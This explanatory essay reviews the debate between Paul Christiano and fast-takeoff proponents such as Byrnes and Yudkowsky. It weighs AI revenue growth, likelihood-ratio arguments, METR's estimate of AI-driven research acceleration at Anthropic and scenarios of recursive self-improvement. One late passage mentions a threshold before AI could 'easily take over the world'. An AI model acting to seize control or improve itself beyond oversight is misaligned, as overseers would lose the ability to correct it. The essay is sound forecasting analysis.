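Christiano's bet that Nvidia would lag other AI companies looked right for a year. From September 2021 to September 2022, Nvidia's shares fell by about 40%, and shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer he had offered as a comparison, fell by about a third. Then ChatGPT sharply increased demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's value rose ninefold, from about $550 billion at the time of the debate to more than $5 trillion in October 2025, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times.

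The markup also grew, although Christiano had predicted it would shrink. Nvidia sold its products for 2.9 times their direct cost in the year to January 2022 (a gross margin of 65%), 4 times in the year to January 2025 (75%) and 3.5 times in the following year (71%). These figures cover the whole company, including its chips for video games, so they can't be compared with Christiano's tenfold estimate for GPUs.

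Christiano may have been early rather than entirely wrong about competition. Google now rents out its own AI chips on a large scale, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. So far, demand has grown fast enough that Nvidia still has high margins. Christiano expected AI spending to rise sharply, but he misjudged which company would profit most.

### When would revenue reach $1 trillion and $10 trillion?

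If revenue multiplies by *g* each year, a tenfold rise takes ln 10 / ln *g* years. That is 3.3 years if revenue doubles annually and 2.1 years if it triples. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has to grow about 8.3-fold to go from $120 billion to $1 trillion, which takes 3.1 years if it doubles annually and 1.9 years if it triples. The table counts from late 2026 and includes their recent pace of about fourfold growth a year.

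| Annual growth | $1 trillion a year | $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| ×2 | End of 2029 | Spring 2033 |
| ×3 | Autumn 2028 | Late 2030 |
| ×4 | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |

These dates are for the run rate, and a full year's recognized revenue would reach the same levels some months later. Including other AI companies would make the dates slightly earlier.

Growth will probably slow before then. Companies that grow very fast when small nearly always slow down as they get bigger. Amazon's revenue passed $100 billion in 2015 and was a little over $700 billion ten years later. Even at the slowest rate in the table, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow by more than that in three years. OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn may be an early sign of slowing. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell sharply from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year.

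Computing power is another limit. The two companies' revenue has been quadrupling while the big builders' capital expenditure hasn't quite doubled. Revenue can keep growing faster than capital expenditure for a while if AI takes a growing share of the data centers, or if better models earn more from each chip, but not indefinitely. Anthropic is already short of capacity. It spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and has committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, so the company is relying on much more growth.

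Building enough data centers would eventually strain the world's supply of capital. If the four companies' capital expenditure grew by a factor of 1.8 each year, it would rise tenfold in just under four years, to $7.4 trillion in 2030. That is equivalent to a quarter of the roughly $30 trillion the world now invests each year in buildings, machinery and other long-lasting assets. Lenders would presumably want to see AI earning trillions before financing this.

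## Does the industry's growth show that takeoff will be slow?

The industry's growth makes slow takeoff somewhat more likely. A method Christiano suggested in 2023 implies that $100 billion of annual revenue roughly triples the odds of slow takeoff, but the method depends on assumptions that believers in fast takeoff reject. AI has also begun to speed up AI research while the world economy still grows at its usual rate, which is evidence for fast takeoff.

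### What rising revenue rules out

In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion that year, which he thought was already some evidence about the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is slow, AI revenue will reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, passing every smaller amount on the way. Explosive growth could begin at almost any lower revenue if takeoff is fast, such as $10 million or $10 billion a year. Each time revenue passes one of these amounts without explosive growth beginning, fast takeoff becomes less likely.

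Christiano accepted that this kind of evidence can't favor fast takeoff until takeoff begins. He imagined Alice, who thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob, who thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. Bob's view becomes less likely with every moment that the world survives, even though he never said that any particular moment would be the last.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks fast takeoff is likely, disagreed. He didn't consider language models early versions of AGI, so he saw no reason why a belief about AGI should imply anything about language-model revenue. Physicists can't work out the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy, but they don't trust the law any less for that. Byrnes would forecast the revenue from what the models can do and how big the relevant markets are.

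Byrnes also thought it had always been obvious that AI would earn its first billion dollars. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists had used bad machine translation since the 1990s. Slow takeoff implies that AI will earn more than $1 billion a year, which hardly anyone would have denied, and also something like $100 trillion, which is disputed. He argued that confirming the first prediction provides very little evidence for the second.

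Christiano replied that expecting a fast takeoff means expecting that weaker AI won't transform the world first. If it did, takeoff would be slow, regardless of what people called AGI. Byrnes's view therefore required AI revenue to level off somewhere, and Christiano asked him where. Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might end up about as important as the internet or the car. Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. He also denied that the early successes had been obvious, since nobody could be sure in advance that a network trained to imitate text would handle customer support or write useful code.

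Byrnes expected a plateau because he thought language models were very good at recombining ideas from their training data but couldn't keep inventing new concepts and building on them for long without going astray. He therefore expected them mostly to assist skilled people, not replace them. He thought that once researchers widely knew how to build a system without this weakness, it might become radically superhuman within a couple of years. He restated his position in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which begins with the old scenario of a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes considers his view much closer to that scenario than the views of most safety researchers are.

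Christiano was right that a fast-takeoff view needs a limit on how much earlier AI can earn. But if Byrnes's limit is above $1 trillion, the industry's revenue so far is no evidence against his view.

### How much the evidence is worth

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To calculate one, Christiano supposed that if takeoff is fast, the probability of AI revenue reaching a given level beforehand is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. That range spans six factors of ten, so each has a probability of one sixth.

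Revenue of $1 billion is two factors of ten above the bottom of the range, $10 million. A believer in fast takeoff would have given revenue a two-thirds chance of passing $1 billion, while a believer in slow takeoff was certain that it would, so the ratio is 3/2. Revenue of $100 billion is four of the six factors above the bottom, so the fast-takeoff believer's chance is one third and the ratio is 3. At $1 trillion, the chance is one sixth and the ratio is 6. In general, for annual revenue of *R* dollars, the ratio is 6 / (13 − log₁₀ *R*).

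In 2021, Christiano put the probability of fast takeoff at about 30%, which is odds of 7 to 3 in favor of slow takeoff. A likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of slow takeoff raises those odds to 7 to 1 and lowers the probability of fast takeoff to 12.5%. The same ratio would lower a starting probability of 90% to 75%.

The choice of range matters a great deal, as the table shows. Each row assumes a different answer to how high revenue rises before a fast takeoff.

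| Range of revenue before a fast takeoff | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion, logarithmic | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion, logarithmic | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion, logarithmic | 2 | 4 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion, logarithmic | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion, logarithmic | 1 | 1 |
| $10 million to $10 trillion, even in dollars | 1.01 | 1.1 |

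Christiano offered to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion to be more generous to his opponents. Starting at $1 billion takes account of Byrnes's point that the first billion was obvious. The last row spreads probability evenly across dollar amounts, so 99% of it lies above $100 billion and passing that amount is almost no evidence. A logarithmic scale seems more sensible when people disagree about the order of magnitude, but nobody on the fast-takeoff side agreed to this one. Byrnes objected that Christiano was putting words in his mouth.

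Yudkowsky was a little more specific than Byrnes. In 2021 he said he would start to be surprised, though not very surprised, if AGI drew more investment than a single TSMC chip factory before the end of the world. Such a factory cost between $10 billion and $20 billion, and the AI industry now invests far more than that each year. The growth in investment should therefore count more against Yudkowsky than against someone who never expected AI to stay small.

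One commenter defended him by saying that he could accept a factor-of-four update against his view and still think it the most likely. Christiano agreed that a factor of two or four needn't change anyone's mind on its own. But ten factors of two are enough to lower someone's confidence from 99.9% to 50%, so he thought it would be a mistake to ignore a couple of them every few years.

The same standard applies to Christiano. In early 2022 he wrote that if AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, he might raise his probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. AI did win gold by then. The change he described corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favor of fast takeoff. Combining it with the ratio of 3 in favor of slow takeoff from revenue gives a 25% probability of fast takeoff, close to his original 30%. This is only an exercise with his numbers, and it assumes that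 the two pieces of evidence are independent.

In the 2023 discussion, Christiano also said he had gone from 25% to 50% confidence that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation. He thought rapid growth in revenue and investment was practically certain if deep learning was going to transform the world, and perhaps 25% likely otherwise. Someone can accept this argument and become more confident that transformative AI is near without becoming more confident that takeoff will be slow.

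### Events that were supposed to come later

Christiano's view also implies something about the order of events. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked him what should not happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano named several things:

- prototype factories that build other factories in less than two years
- automated researchers able to do 2020's machine-learning experiments without human input
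- AI that passes a rigorous Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, without being economically valuable
- giant projects in which a company like Google automates itself without much effect on the outside economy

He allowed for these at the beginning of a four-year doubling, because they might be what starts it.

The automated researchers probably exist now. Many machine-learning experiments in 2020 consisted of changing a network's design or training method, running it and comparing the scores. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist system had run such experiments and written them up by itself. One of its three submissions to a conference workshop scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana's staff chose which papers to submit, and workshops have lower standards than the main conference, but AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

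World output is growing at about 3% a year. Christiano could still be right under his exception if a four-year doubling is just beginning, but growth would have to pick up very soon. For output to double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, it has to grow by an average of 19% a year. If it grows by only 3% in 2027, it has to average 25% over the next three years. If it also grows by 3% in 2028, it has to average 37% over the last two. Unless something like this happens, he was wrong about this item on his list.

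Christiano ruled out AI that passes the Turing test but has little economic value. Today's models earn well over $100 billion a year, so even a clear pass wouldn't contradict him. He also had in mind a judge who is better at the task than about 98% of people and who gets several attempts to learn which questions work. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a persona, but those judges were students and online workers who had only five minutes.

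### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Of the four items, the self-automating company bears most directly on takeoff, and Anthropic is the best-documented case. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how much faster the company's research has become. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

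The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Christiano expected takeoff to begin once AI was improving AI about as fast as people had been. Suppose Anthropic's researchers used to make one unit of progress a year and the company now makes two. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, it contributes 0.8 units, close to the one unit that people used to make. If the company now makes only 1.4 units, the lower estimate, AI contributes 0.32. Both figures probably exaggerate how close AI is to doing the work alone, because people still direct it. Christiano also expected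 people and AI together to outperform AI alone for some time.

On Christiano's rough schedule, the pace would double when AI took over the research and double again about six months later. METR's estimate looks much like the first doubling. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the faster pace from October 2025. If AI had taken over the research then, the second doubling would have come in about April 2026, yet the October 2026 estimate was still only about twofold. It seems more likely that AI hasn't taken over the research yet, particularly since METR thought other factors mattered more in late 2025.

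A second doubling could still come soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, and Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

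Christiano also expected acceleration, so acceleration by itself isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's view. They disagreed about how much the rest of the economy would change before it happened.

### Could AI take over research while the industry is still small?

Hardware and software are still well short of the 10 to 20% of GDP that Christiano expected by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue keeps quadrupling, it will be about $500 billion a year at the end of 2027, or 0.4% of world output. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies were growing at an annualized eightfold rate earlier in 2026. Even at that rate, the two companies' revenue would be only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, less than 1% of world output. If AI takes over AI research by then, Christiano's figure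 will be far too high.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, pointed out that slow takeoff doesn't fit well with short timelines. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, on Christiano's view the world economy should already be doubling in 2029. An economy growing at 3% can't gradually reach that rate in three years.

AI research can speed up before the wider economy does because it needs few new factories at first. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, imagined a developer that trains an AGI over four months and then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run copies of it. Training takes so much more computing than running a copy that the developer could run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher. If doubling the quality of AI software takes 4 million researcher-years, the copies could do it in weeks.

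But the copies might spend most of their time waiting for chips, because machine-learning research depends on experiments that need them, and Anthropic is already short of computing power. Davidson's model allows for such bottlenecks, and his central forecast still had AI going from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years.

Christiano had considered this possibility in 2021. In the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, AI would completely replace human researchers before it had any physical effect on the economy. The software would then improve enormously before anyone could build much with it. He called this scenario unlikely but coherent. It now looks considerably more likely, although AI has already had some physical effect, since companies are building data centers on a huge scale.

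Takeoff could still count as slow by Christiano's four-year doubling test even if AI took over AI research while the industry was small. The AI would still need robots, power plants and factories to double world output, and these take time to build. World output could therefore double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Christiano would then have passed his own test but been wrong about how large the industry would be when AI took over the research.

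### Later verdicts

In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that he thought the massive investment in AI favored slower takeoff by about two to one. He gave a 3% chance that a small team with very little computing power would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. But he gave a 10% chance that AI would suddenly jump ahead by at least two years of ordinary progress before it could fully automate AI research.

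Others thought the evidence that would settle the debate hadn't arrived yet. One LessWrong commenter argued that believers in fast takeoff had always expected smooth progress to end when AI could do AI research, so seeing it before then was only mildly surprising. The commenter offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's four-year doubling would not come first, because AI's capabilities were growing much faster than the economic value it produced.

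In 2026 another LessWrong writer called the small economic effect of AI a win for Yudkowsky. The writer argued that people in 2021 would have been amazed by today's coding agents, and more amazed to learn that anyone could buy them and that the economy had barely changed. Christiano had said that this kind of mismatch between AI's abilities and its economic effect would count against him. A commenter replied that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of American GDP and rising very fast, and thought Yudkowsky's view had implied much less revenue.

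The same commenter said that Christiano seemed to have expected more than $10 trillion of revenue before AI could easily take over the world. That figure is closer to what Christiano wrote in 2023 than to the vaguer "trillions" he wrote in 2021. The commenter thought revenue now looked unlikely to reach that level first, and believed that Christiano had changed his mind. Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and has said little in public about takeoff since.

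The commenter still judged the outcome closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's on a logarithmic scale, expecting revenue to pass $1 trillion first and considering $10 trillion plausible. Revenue of $1 trillion is a tenth of $10 trillion and a hundred times $10 billion, so Christiano was closer if Yudkowsky's view implied about $10 billion. But Yudkowsky never named a figure, and if his view allowed for $500 billion, $1 trillion would be closer to Yudkowsky's view.
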